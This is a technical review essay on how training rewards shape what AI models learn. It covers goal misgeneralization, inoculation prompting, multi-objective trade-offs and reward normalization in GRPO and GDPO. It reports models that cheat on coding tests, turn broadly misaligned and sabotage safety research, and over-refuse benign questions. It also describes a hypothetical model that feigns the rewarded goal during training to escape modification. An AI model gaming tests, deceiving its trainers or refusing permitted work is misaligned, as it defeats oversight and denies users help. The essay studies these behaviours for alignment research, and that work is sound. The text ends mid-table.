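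Three other experiments gave similar results. An agent that learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another learned to reach a yellow line, and when given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. A third earned points only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent typically collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

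CoinRun is still a standard example of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain the concept. But these agents may not have represented any goal internally, and their tendency to run right might be only a habit. Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness by behaviour: a policy is goal-directed if the pursuit of some reward explains what it does better than a fixed routine does. They also found that the part of the CoinRun network that chose actions had learned a different proxy from the part that estimated future reward, so it is unclear that the network as a whole had one goal.

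The learning method also matters. *CoinRun* (2023) reproduced the failure with a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels. A second agent, which used an algorithm called ACE and continued to learn in the new levels without any information about reward there, went for the coin in its new position.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the reward

The strongest recent evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a technique for training language models. Developers add to the training prompts an instruction that requests or permits some unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. Training can reinforce the same answers with or without the instruction.

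Two groups developed the idea independently and published it under the same title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on this data without added instructions learned both traits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered ordinary prompts in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

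They then studied emergent misalignment, seen earlier when models trained on insecure code also behaved badly in other areas. They used three datasets, one each of insecure code, cheating on tasks and eccentric tastes in art. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment for all three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

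Tan and colleagues checked whether training with one prompt and testing with another is enough to weaken any learned behaviour. They used a placebo that closely resembled an effective instruction but left out its statement that the code often contained subtle errors. The placebo gave no protection, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

They suggest that an instruction works by making the training answers less surprising. In the toy network with weights b and u, the log-odds of answering in Spanish are z = b + u·s, where s is 1 when the prompt contains the instruction. A Spanish training example pushes z up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives to Spanish. The push on the general weight b is 0.99 if p is 0.01, but only 0.05 if the network already follows the instruction and p is 0.95. A placebo leaves p low, so b gets nearly the full push.

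This account predicts that the more strongly an instruction elicits a behaviour before training, the better it should suppress that behaviour afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured this relationship in the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper.

| Unwanted behaviour in the training data | Model | Correlation between eliciting and suppressing |
|---|---|---|
| Code written to pass only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
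| Telling users that their mathematics is right | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies to Reddit posts | Qwen-2-7B | 0.69 |

The method of picking prompts failed in a fifth case, Qwen-2-7B on the coding task, because none of the instructions elicited any cheating beforehand. Some of them still worked as inoculations, while irrelevant instructions, such as one to avoid C#, did much worse. The technique can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

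### The same test with reinforcement learning

Both of those papers used fine-tuning on fixed answers. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. When the system prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the permission breaks a link between cheating and malice that models acquire in pretraining. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun to use such prompts in training Claude.

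In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They made the tests wrong for 103 coding problems, so that passing them required a trick such as exiting the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so on nearly every problem. These models became more misaligned without permission to cheat, but with a prompt describing the cheating as aligned behaviour, they scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. However, another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

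Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that cheated but had not been trained on the documents. A model's stated view of a behaviour is evidently a poor guide to how training on it will generalize.

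Earlier training can help in other cases. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only when that token is present. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned on the same data and prompts but not trained on the documents. On broader tests the rates were 17% and 41%. The result didn't hold up reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting did as well or better. Still, the two 120-billion-parameter models behaved differently after the same fine-tuning because their earlier training differed.

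An instruction is part of the input, so adding one changes the training problem, and these experiments therefore varied more than the goal. A model that cheats when told to has learned a sensible rule, so it is unsurprising that it behaves well when not told to. But the placebo also changed the input, and it gave no protection. The model's existing understanding of the words explains that difference, while the reward formula does not.

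### What inoculation leaves behind

In the Hitler experiment described earlier, inoculation hid a persona that the training instruction could bring back. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem after training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" drew misaligned answers from the trained model that they did not draw from the original. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the suppressed behaviour more strongly when it produces an internal state closer to the one the inoculation instruction produces. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparisons of the text alone.

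The leftover behaviour seems weaker when training is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. The original instruction later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the trivia answers, and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. These differences may help explain Anthropic's better results, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) did test it, and two small Qwen models cheated almost every time with the inoculating sentence and almost never without it.

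Wichers and colleagues add that inoculation may weaken over longer training, and that in two of six models it increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour. All these results also fit the separate-habits view, since much of what changed was the context in which a behaviour appears. They count against predicting a model's general character from its rewards alone.

### Where the analogy from objectives to goals breaks

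The convexity argument links an efficient policy to a weighted sum of its scores, but treating that sum as the model's goal involves four errors.

Many goals earn the same training scores, even when each goal is a weighted sum. Suppose a model can choose among explanations that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7) for accuracy and clarity. The balanced explanation is best for any weight on accuracy between 0.3 and 0.7, so a model that weights both qualities equally and one that weights accuracy twice as heavily as clarity both choose it. If the options are instead (9, 0) and (3, 7), the first model picks the second option, which it values at 5 rather than 4.5, while the other model picks the first, which it values at 6 rather than about 4.3. Training that included only choices like the original one could not have determined which of these models would result.

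**Pareto optimality places no constraint on inputs outside training.** The expected score on objective i is

J_i(π) = Σ D(x) r_i(x, π),

where D(x) is the probability of input x in training and r_i(x, π) is the policy's average reward on that input. If D(x) is zero, the policy can do anything at all on x without changing any score. Two policies that agree on every training input are either both Pareto optimal or both not, even if one is helpful and the other malicious everywhere else. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture, its earlier training and the learning algorithm, none of which appears in the formula.

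**Real training runs stop before they reach the Pareto front.** Any model that maximizes a positively weighted sum of its training scores is Pareto optimal, so a model short of the front maximizes no such sum. It may come close and still fail badly on some tasks. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a model can be within 0.01 of the best possible average and still score 0 on 1% of its tasks. The order in which abilities develop also matters. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that networks may learn to pursue proxies first, because pursuing the base objective also requires working out how the proxies relate to it. An early strategy can persist, as it did in the small models that settled on copying hints even though solving the arithmetic would have earned more reward.

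**A model can represent the source of its signals.** Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that wants to reach corner B of a grid while training rewards it for reaching corner A. It will make five attempts, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B on the first attempt, the training program changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training attempts, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three. The base objective scores whether the robot reaches A, not why it goes there. This robot and one that wants A therefore both get full marks during training, and the program has no mistake to correct in either.

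The robot's strategy makes sense only if its goal extends beyond the next update, it can model what training rewards, and it predicts that the threat of modification will end. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis of when such deception would occur speculative. Their distinction between internalizing an objective and modelling it is useful even without deception, because a network can model exactly what its graders reward and still optimize for something else.

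### Whether wider training would settle the goal

A natural reply is that mistaken goals survive only because training is narrow. A goal unrelated to reward should eventually lead the model to an action that earns less reward, and training will then weaken the goal.

The game experiments support this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. The maze agent's behavior changed less readily. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite big.

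Hubinger and colleagues doubt that broad coverage of situations in training is enough to give a model the right objective. For every wrong objective that is easier to learn than the right one, training would need to include a situation in which the two disagree and the right one scores better. If the right objective takes n bits to describe, roughly 2ⁿ objectives have shorter descriptions, so Hubinger and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow exponentially with n.

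That is probably too pessimistic about goals that often conflict with the reward, because a single case can rule out many of them. A goal that conflicts with the reward in 2% of cases has only about a 1.8% chance of getting through 200 random cases without a mistake. Even with 2¹⁰⁰ such goals, about 3,400 cases would bring the expected number remaining below one. Doubling the description length from 100 to 200 bits would only double the number of cases needed. This calculation makes the idealized assumption that training discards any goal after one mistake, but it shows why the reply is persuasive.

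It holds when the training cases separate the goals, the reward favours the right one, and the model acts on its goal during training. It fails when a goal conflicts with reward only in situations training never includes, or when a model, like the grid robot, acts as if it had the rewarded goal. It also does not prevent reward-seeking, because wherever the grader makes mistakes, a model that aims for a high grade earns more reward than one that aims to help its user.

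## Do large networks face trade-offs between signals?

The weighted-objective view and the separate-habits view both assume that signals conflict. If a large enough network could fully satisfy every signal, it would not have to compromise between them, and conflict would not cause it to develop separate habits. Whether a network can do this depends on whether the signals come from separate tasks or score the same answer.

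### Tasks that compete for capacity

Hu and colleagues analyzed the effect of capacity in a very simple network. A shared layer of q units feeds k output layers, one for each task. Every layer is linear, so the network only multiplies and adds. All tasks receive the same input but predict different quantities, and the loss is the squared error. No task's best linear prediction is a weighted sum of the other tasks' best linear predictions.

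When the shared layer's width q is at least the number of tasks k, the layer can represent the best predictions for all k tasks, so every task reaches its lowest loss at once. The Pareto front is then a single point, and minimizing the weighted sum of losses with any positive weights reaches it. The same holds for an ordinary nonlinear network that is wide enough. With n training examples, nk hidden units are enough to fit every example of every task. The proof gives each task its own block of n units and computes that task's output from those units alone.

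When q is smaller than k, the tasks compete. In a network with one shared unit, the unit's outputs for all the training examples form a vector, and so do each task's best predictions. Each output layer can only stretch, shrink or reverse the unit's vector. If each task's vector has length 1, the task's score is the squared inner product of that vector with the direction of the unit's vector, and its avoidable loss is 1 minus the score.

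Suppose there are three tasks and the inner product between any two of their vectors is −0.2. These are some of the achievable scores.

| Shared unit | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours task 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Favours tasks 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The balanced network is Pareto optimal, but no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted score. If the three task weights add up to one, the largest is at least ⅓. The network that favours the task with the largest weight therefore has a weighted score of at least 0.2 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.4, while the balanced network scores 0.36 under any weights.

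This happens because an output layer can reverse the shared vector's sign. Each pattern of signs across the tasks produces its own curved surface of achievable scores, and the achievable set is the union of 2ᵏ⁻¹ such surfaces, four in this example. The balanced point lies in a valley where three of them meet. It has no supporting plane because each surface would require a plane with a different tilt.

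For one shared unit, Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums reach the entire front if the signs of the tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two have a negative inner product. Under mild technical assumptions, weighted sums miss part of the front if no such flips exist. In the example, reversing task 1's vector fixes two of the three pairs, but the inner product for tasks 2 and 3 remains −0.2. If the vectors point in random directions, the chance of meeting the condition falls exponentially as tasks are added. A similar theorem covers q = k − 1, but the cases between q = 1 and q = k − 1 remain open.

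The failure also appears in real data. Hu and colleagues trained one-unit networks to predict three torques from robot data, using 100,000 random sets of fixed task weights. The solutions clustered where the networks did well on only one or two tasks. MGDA, which recomputes the task weights at every step, found balanced solutions that training with fixed weights had missed.

Randomizing between networks removes the problem, as the convexity argument implies. Picking at random one of the three networks that each favour a single task gives every task an average of 0.40, which is better than the balanced network's 0.36. In the translation experiments by Xin and colleagues, fixed weights did as well as any special algorithm. This does not contradict the theorem, because those networks were nonlinear and far larger.

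Even a large network faces a trade-off if tasks with different targets must share an output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Small Towers Make Big Differences*, consider two tasks that share every parameter and therefore get the same prediction. If the right number is 0 for one task and 10 for the other, an output of 3 has squared errors of 9 and 49. For any output between 0 and 10, the square roots of the two errors add up to 10, so lowering one raises the other, however large the network is. If some parameters are reserved for each task, both errors can be zero. A language model can give each task a different output without reserved parameters if the prompt shows which task it faces.

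With ample capacity, the weighted-objective view is true but uninformative. A policy that is best on every task is optimal under any weights, so nobody could infer the training weights from its behaviour. Ample capacity also removes the persistent conflict that the separate-habits view uses to explain why tasks would separate. The network could still have separate habits, since the proof for nonlinear networks builds one from k unconnected blocks, but a network that shared units between related tasks could fit the data equally well.

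### Whether language models have enough room

A language model has to learn a vast number of tasks, many of them rare. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies which of these tasks a network learns when its capacity is limited. In the paper's simplified linear model, a network with room for N features keeps the N most useful ones. A feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task.

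Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by share of the data, the common task's first five features contribute about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature contributes 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task, so it needs room for at least five to learn anything about the rare task.

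Smaller networks also forget more. A rare example changes the weights a little, and updates from common tasks undo the change before the next rare example arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so their gradients are weak and progress on the rare task can accumulate.

To test this on language models, Huang and colleagues trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. They added two invented tasks to the training text, at rates from about a thousand examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. The researchers also compared gradients on the neurons that handled one of the tasks, using cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradients from ordinary text had an average similarity of 0.10 with the task's direction,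 and the similarity varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was below 0.0001 and the similarity varied much less.

The frequent gradient conflicts that Guo and colleagues found may therefore do little harm in a large network, because when two gradients are nearly perpendicular, a step along one barely affects the other task.

The experiment is good evidence that more capacity reduces competition between separate tasks, at least up to 4 billion parameters. It doesn't suggest that the competition ever ends, because a larger network starts learning rarer tasks, which then compete for its limited capacity. Safety prompts made up 5% of one of Beam's reinforcement learning mixtures, so they weren't rare as a group, but some kinds of harmful request might be.

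Studies of later training stages show no such clear benefit from size. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) examined reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which practice on some problems can make a model worse at others. This interference was more severe in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion. When each model had many attempts at a problem, the larger one could even solve fewer problems than the smaller one. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), which fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on others, found that harm varied only mildly with size and was most common in medium-sized models.

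The harm from training on several domains may be small. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a model trained this way did better than a specialist mathematics model on 16 of 30 competition problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. Chance could easily produce that split, so the result is better evidence that mixing domains does no serious harm than that it helps.

### Two rewards for one answer

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. One reward gives them 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. If the first reward has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the answers are worth w and 1 − w. The best policy always gives the first answer when w is 0.6 and the second when w is 0.4. The average rewards add up to 1 under every policy, so a larger network can't raise one without lowering the other.

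Actual reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let p be the probability of the first answer, and suppose the starting policy chooses evenly. With a penalty of strength b, training maximizes

pw + (1 − p)(1 − w) − b[p log 2p + (1 − p) log 2(1 − p)].

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when p is one half. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

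log(p/(1 − p)) = (2w − 1)/b.

| Weight w | Penalty b | Log-odds | Probability of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The formula does not include the size of the network. A larger network can help only by changing the available answers, for example if it is more capable and finds a third answer that satisfies both rewards.

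The table also complicates the weighted-objective view, because a model's choices don't reveal the weights unless the penalty is known. A model that gives the first answer 60% of the time may have learned from a weight of 0.6 under a strong penalty or 0.52 under a weak one. Its mixture of answers isn't a sign of separate habits either, since the prompt is the same each time and has no cue that could trigger one habit or the other.

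The penalty produces this stable mixture only if it is measured from a fixed starting policy. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* analyses the same two-answer case with a penalty measured from the current policy at each update. Each update adds (2w − 1)/b to the log-odds of the first answer. With w = 0.6 and b = 2, the probability of that answer reaches 0.73 after 10 updates and 0.99 after 50.

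Its experiments trained small models with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity at once. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a final accuracy of 53.5% on mathematics problems when trained for accuracy alone, and 35.9% when trained on an equally weighted sum of all three rewards. In a summarization task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, becoming more faithful to the source but covering very little of it.

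However, the same mathematics training improved all three scores in Qwen3-1.7B under eight of the ten methods tested. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from its peak in all but Qwen3-8B. The Qwen2.5 models seem to have fallen short of the Pareto front by learning the easy rewards at the expense of the hard one. Size evidently does not explain the difference between the models, and the rewards do not inevitably conflict, since a mathematics answer can be correct, clear and fairly short.

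### Cases that look the same

A network also can't treat two cases differently if it can't tell them apart. This matters in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, a study of simulated medical consultations by Murphy and Saenz (2026). They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, to question a patient simulator and then choose an action. The reward was the value of the action for that patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 per question.

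In one task the model had to diagnose chest or abdominal complaints, and in another it had to decide on prescription refill requests. The refill model first learned from demonstrations of careful questioning.

| Task and stage | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, before reinforcement learning | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, after | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
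| Refills, before reinforcement learning | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refills, after | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

In both tasks, the total score rose while results for high-risk patients got worse. The diagnosis test had only 2 high-risk cases among 60, so its drop is very weak evidence. The refill test had 7 among 60 and showed a much larger drop, but that result comes from a single training run.

Training allowed this because losing 0.163 on 7 of 60 cases lowers the overall average by only 0.019. Asking fewer questions added about 0.045 per case, and the remaining gain must have come from better decisions about the other patients. A sum that weights cases by frequency would therefore rise despite the loss on those 7 cases.

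Even so, the diagnosis model had not found the best policy for that sum. When Murphy and Saenz added a training reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, its average on the original measure rose to 0.313 overall and 0.157 for high-risk cases. Both averages were better than with training on the outcome alone, so the apparent trade-off was partly a failure of training. With the extra reward, the refill model's high-risk average was still only 0.043.

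It matters for the separate-habits view that the condition is hidden at the start. A habit reserved for emergencies needs a cue, and the model has to ask a question to get it. After training, the model asked less, so it more often treated emergencies like other cases.

### Whether safety training costs capability

Researchers call a loss of capability from safety training an alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. To a first approximation, a small step of safety training lowers the reasoning score only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict.

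Early results suggested that larger models could be aligned without losing capability. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviews work from 2022 in which training on human preferences lowered the general test scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. The loss reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the safety dataset that made a reasoning model safer also reduced its capability more.

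More recent methods reportedly avoid most of that loss. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters behave much more safely with their written reasoning switched off, so these networks evidently already have room for both safe behavior and reasoning. The paper's method trains a model to make its safety decision before it starts reasoning, and the resulting models kept their reasoning ability.

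Sun and colleagues instead remove the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with reasoning. They report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Their training also includes mathematics and coding tasks, which would themselves help preserve reasoning, so the change to the gradient may not fully explain the result. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text about AI behaviour to pretraining, likewise reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

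Making a model safer can also make it refuse too much. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) asked models about the cultures of 16 countries. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones. Across 17 models, the gap between the two rates had almost no correlation with model size (0.17, well within the range expected by chance). Within two model families, the gap grew with each stage of training, from demonstrations to preference data to checkable rewards. *aiXamine* (2026) also found that models with the same base but different safety training could differ dramatically, although very small models seemed unable to learn complex safety behaviour.

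Size may matter more for how much compute safety training takes. Canale measured the training compute needed to bring Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to a fixed safety target. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. For risky stated dispositions, it grew as the 0.48th power of size, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much. The results for sycophancy were inconclusive. Growth was steeper among the largest models, so these rates may not extend to frontier models.

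*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from its survey that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. That seems right, because if two training methods leave the same base model equally safe but with different reasoning scores, the worse result is not on the Pareto front. Much of the measured safety tax reflects how the model was trained more than any exchange rate between safety and capability, so it is a poor guide to what the model values. A low tax also doesn't show that safety and reasoning are separate habits, since a single disposition to think carefully about requests could support both.

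## Do the stated weights decide what is learned?

A developer can write training code that gives accuracy twice the weight of brevity. The updates may still favour brevity, because later steps rescale the signals before they reach the network. A signal's effective weight is its actual influence on the updates. If a trained model acts as though it maximizes a weighted sum, predicting its choices requires the effective weights, which developers seldom measure.

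### Equal shares, unequal gradients

The simplest way to weight tasks equally is to draw the same number of prompts from each. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) did this with two mixtures of tasks. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion. One mixture combined programming, competition mathematics, questions about financial tables and a number puzzle called Countdown. The other combined three mathematics datasets, one of them basic arithmetic.

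In the larger Qwen model, the squared gradient length for programming was up to 15 times that for competition mathematics, and the squared gradient length for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the harder mathematics datasets. If two tasks have equal weights and perpendicular gradients, and one squared gradient length is 33 times the other, a small step along the average gradient should improve the task with the larger gradient about 33 times as much as the other task.

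Gains in reward did not follow that pattern. Wu and colleagues measured a task's learning gain at a given step as its average reward just after the step minus its average reward just before. Programming had some of the lowest gains in its mixture, and arithmetic gained the least of the three mathematics tasks in the second half of training. Neither the tasks' rewards nor the lengths of their prompts and answers explained the differences in gradient size.

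Wu and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that gradient size also depends on how sharply a task's loss curves. For a loss f = ax²/2, the squared gradient is a²x² = 2af, so two tasks with the same loss left to remove can have very different gradients if a differs. This explains why a large gradient need not mean much room for improvement, but not fully why the task with the large gradient failed to improve faster. That may partly reflect how the gradients were measured, since they were computed only for the network's last attention block.

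Wu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train more on tasks with larger gradients. They drew more prompts from those tasks while guaranteeing each task at least 10%. The average test score fell in five of six comparisons, for example from 69.7 to 66.0 for the larger Qwen model on the mathematics mixture. So gradient size is a poor guide to where extra training helps. The test does not show that evening out the gradients would help, and they leave methods for doing so, such as PCGrad, to later work.

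### How GRPO rescales rewards

After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO in its standard form also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of answer i. When there are several rewards, R is usually their weighted sum.

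In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show how dividing by the standard deviation affects a group of two answers with two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer passes neither test and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the better answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. The gap doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so GRPO produces the same advantages in both cases. Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, so an answer that wins on both rewards gets a positive contribution to its advantage from each.

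| Total rewards | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

(GDPO also rescales all the advantages in a batch together at the end, which leaves the two cases distinct.)

The division can cancel a stated weight altogether. Suppose two answers are both wrong, but one earns a bonus for tidy formatting, with weight λ. The total rewards are 0 and λ, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether λ is 1 or 0.01. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives this effect for groups of agents in which every attempt fails. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same problem in groups where every answer is right and a mild discount favours shorter ones, so that rewards of 0.99 and 0.98 produce advantages as large as rewards of 1 and 0. A tiny reward added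 as a tie-breaker therefore produces a full-sized signal whenever the other rewards are tied.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if the model solves a problem with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, GRPO's expected update scales with √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, it would scale with p(1 − p). A problem the model solves 99% of the time therefore counts a fifth as much as one it solves half the time, instead of a twenty-fifth as much.

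When several rewards vary at once, the one that varies most has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Suppose two rewards each have a stated weight of one, but their standard deviations are 1 and 5. The total's standard deviation is √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and the first reward has little effect on the advantage.

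Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model came to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. When they normalized each reward separately, as GDPO later did, both scores rose slightly. A judge model preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO's.

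### GDPO's results and the objections to it

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. On tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. With the division removed from GRPO, the model produced no correctly formatted outputs.

On mathematics problems, models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4% on AIME competition problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO, and its answers broke the length limit less often after GDPO. It had scored 29.8% before either method was applied, so GDPO kept accuracy about the same while making answers much shorter. GDPO's advantage was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, and GRPO was slightly more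 accurate on two of the five tests.

In the most informative experiment on stated weights, which used that larger model, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of AIME answers over the limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, and the smaller model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its accuracy dropped.

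Changing the reward's form worked better. When an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers exceeding the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on this conditional reward then lengthened answers steadily, as expected. So adjusting a weight can have a predictable effect, but apparently only after the developer has stopped the model from earning the easy reward without also earning the harder one.

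*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, reaches the same conclusion about conditional rewards but is much more critical of normalizing each reward separately. Four variants of separate normalization all failed to beat a baseline that made the extra rewards depend on correctness. The paper says the plain version, with five rewards, failed because the correctness signal became diluted. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one of the four runs ran out of memory and the lessons are summaries of logs. Dilution is still a real risk, because separate normalization brings a trivial reward up to the same scale as an important one.

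A deeper objection is that GDPO gives up the fixed weighted sum. If a developer really means the stated weights, answers with the same weighted total should count as equally good, and there is no reason to train the model to tell them apart. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding the rewards first hides every difference between such answers, and counts this as a loss of information. The paper also applies GDPO to continuous rewards for image captions and finds that it improves on GRPO.

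GDPO in effect divides each weight by the reward's standard deviation within the group of answers. If eight of 16 answers pass a test, passing raises an answer's advantage by about 2 relative to failing. If only one passes, the difference is about 4, so the test has twice the effective weight. The effective weights therefore change from prompt to prompt. This may be a sensible way to learn hard skills, but it makes the finished model's priorities harder to infer from the training code.

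GDPO does not recover every distinction either. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, each earning a total of 1: two pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. The two normalized rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero for each answer, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here.

Later methods try to fix the scale problem in other ways. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum of the rewards and changes only GRPO's divisor. The new divisor depends only on how strongly the rewards correlate with one another, whereas the ordinary one depends on how widely each reward varies. Every answer in a group shares the same divisor, so within the group the rewards keep their stated weights relative to one another. Hu, Jing and colleagues trained Qwen coding models on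 seven rewards and averaged the results of four programming tests.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
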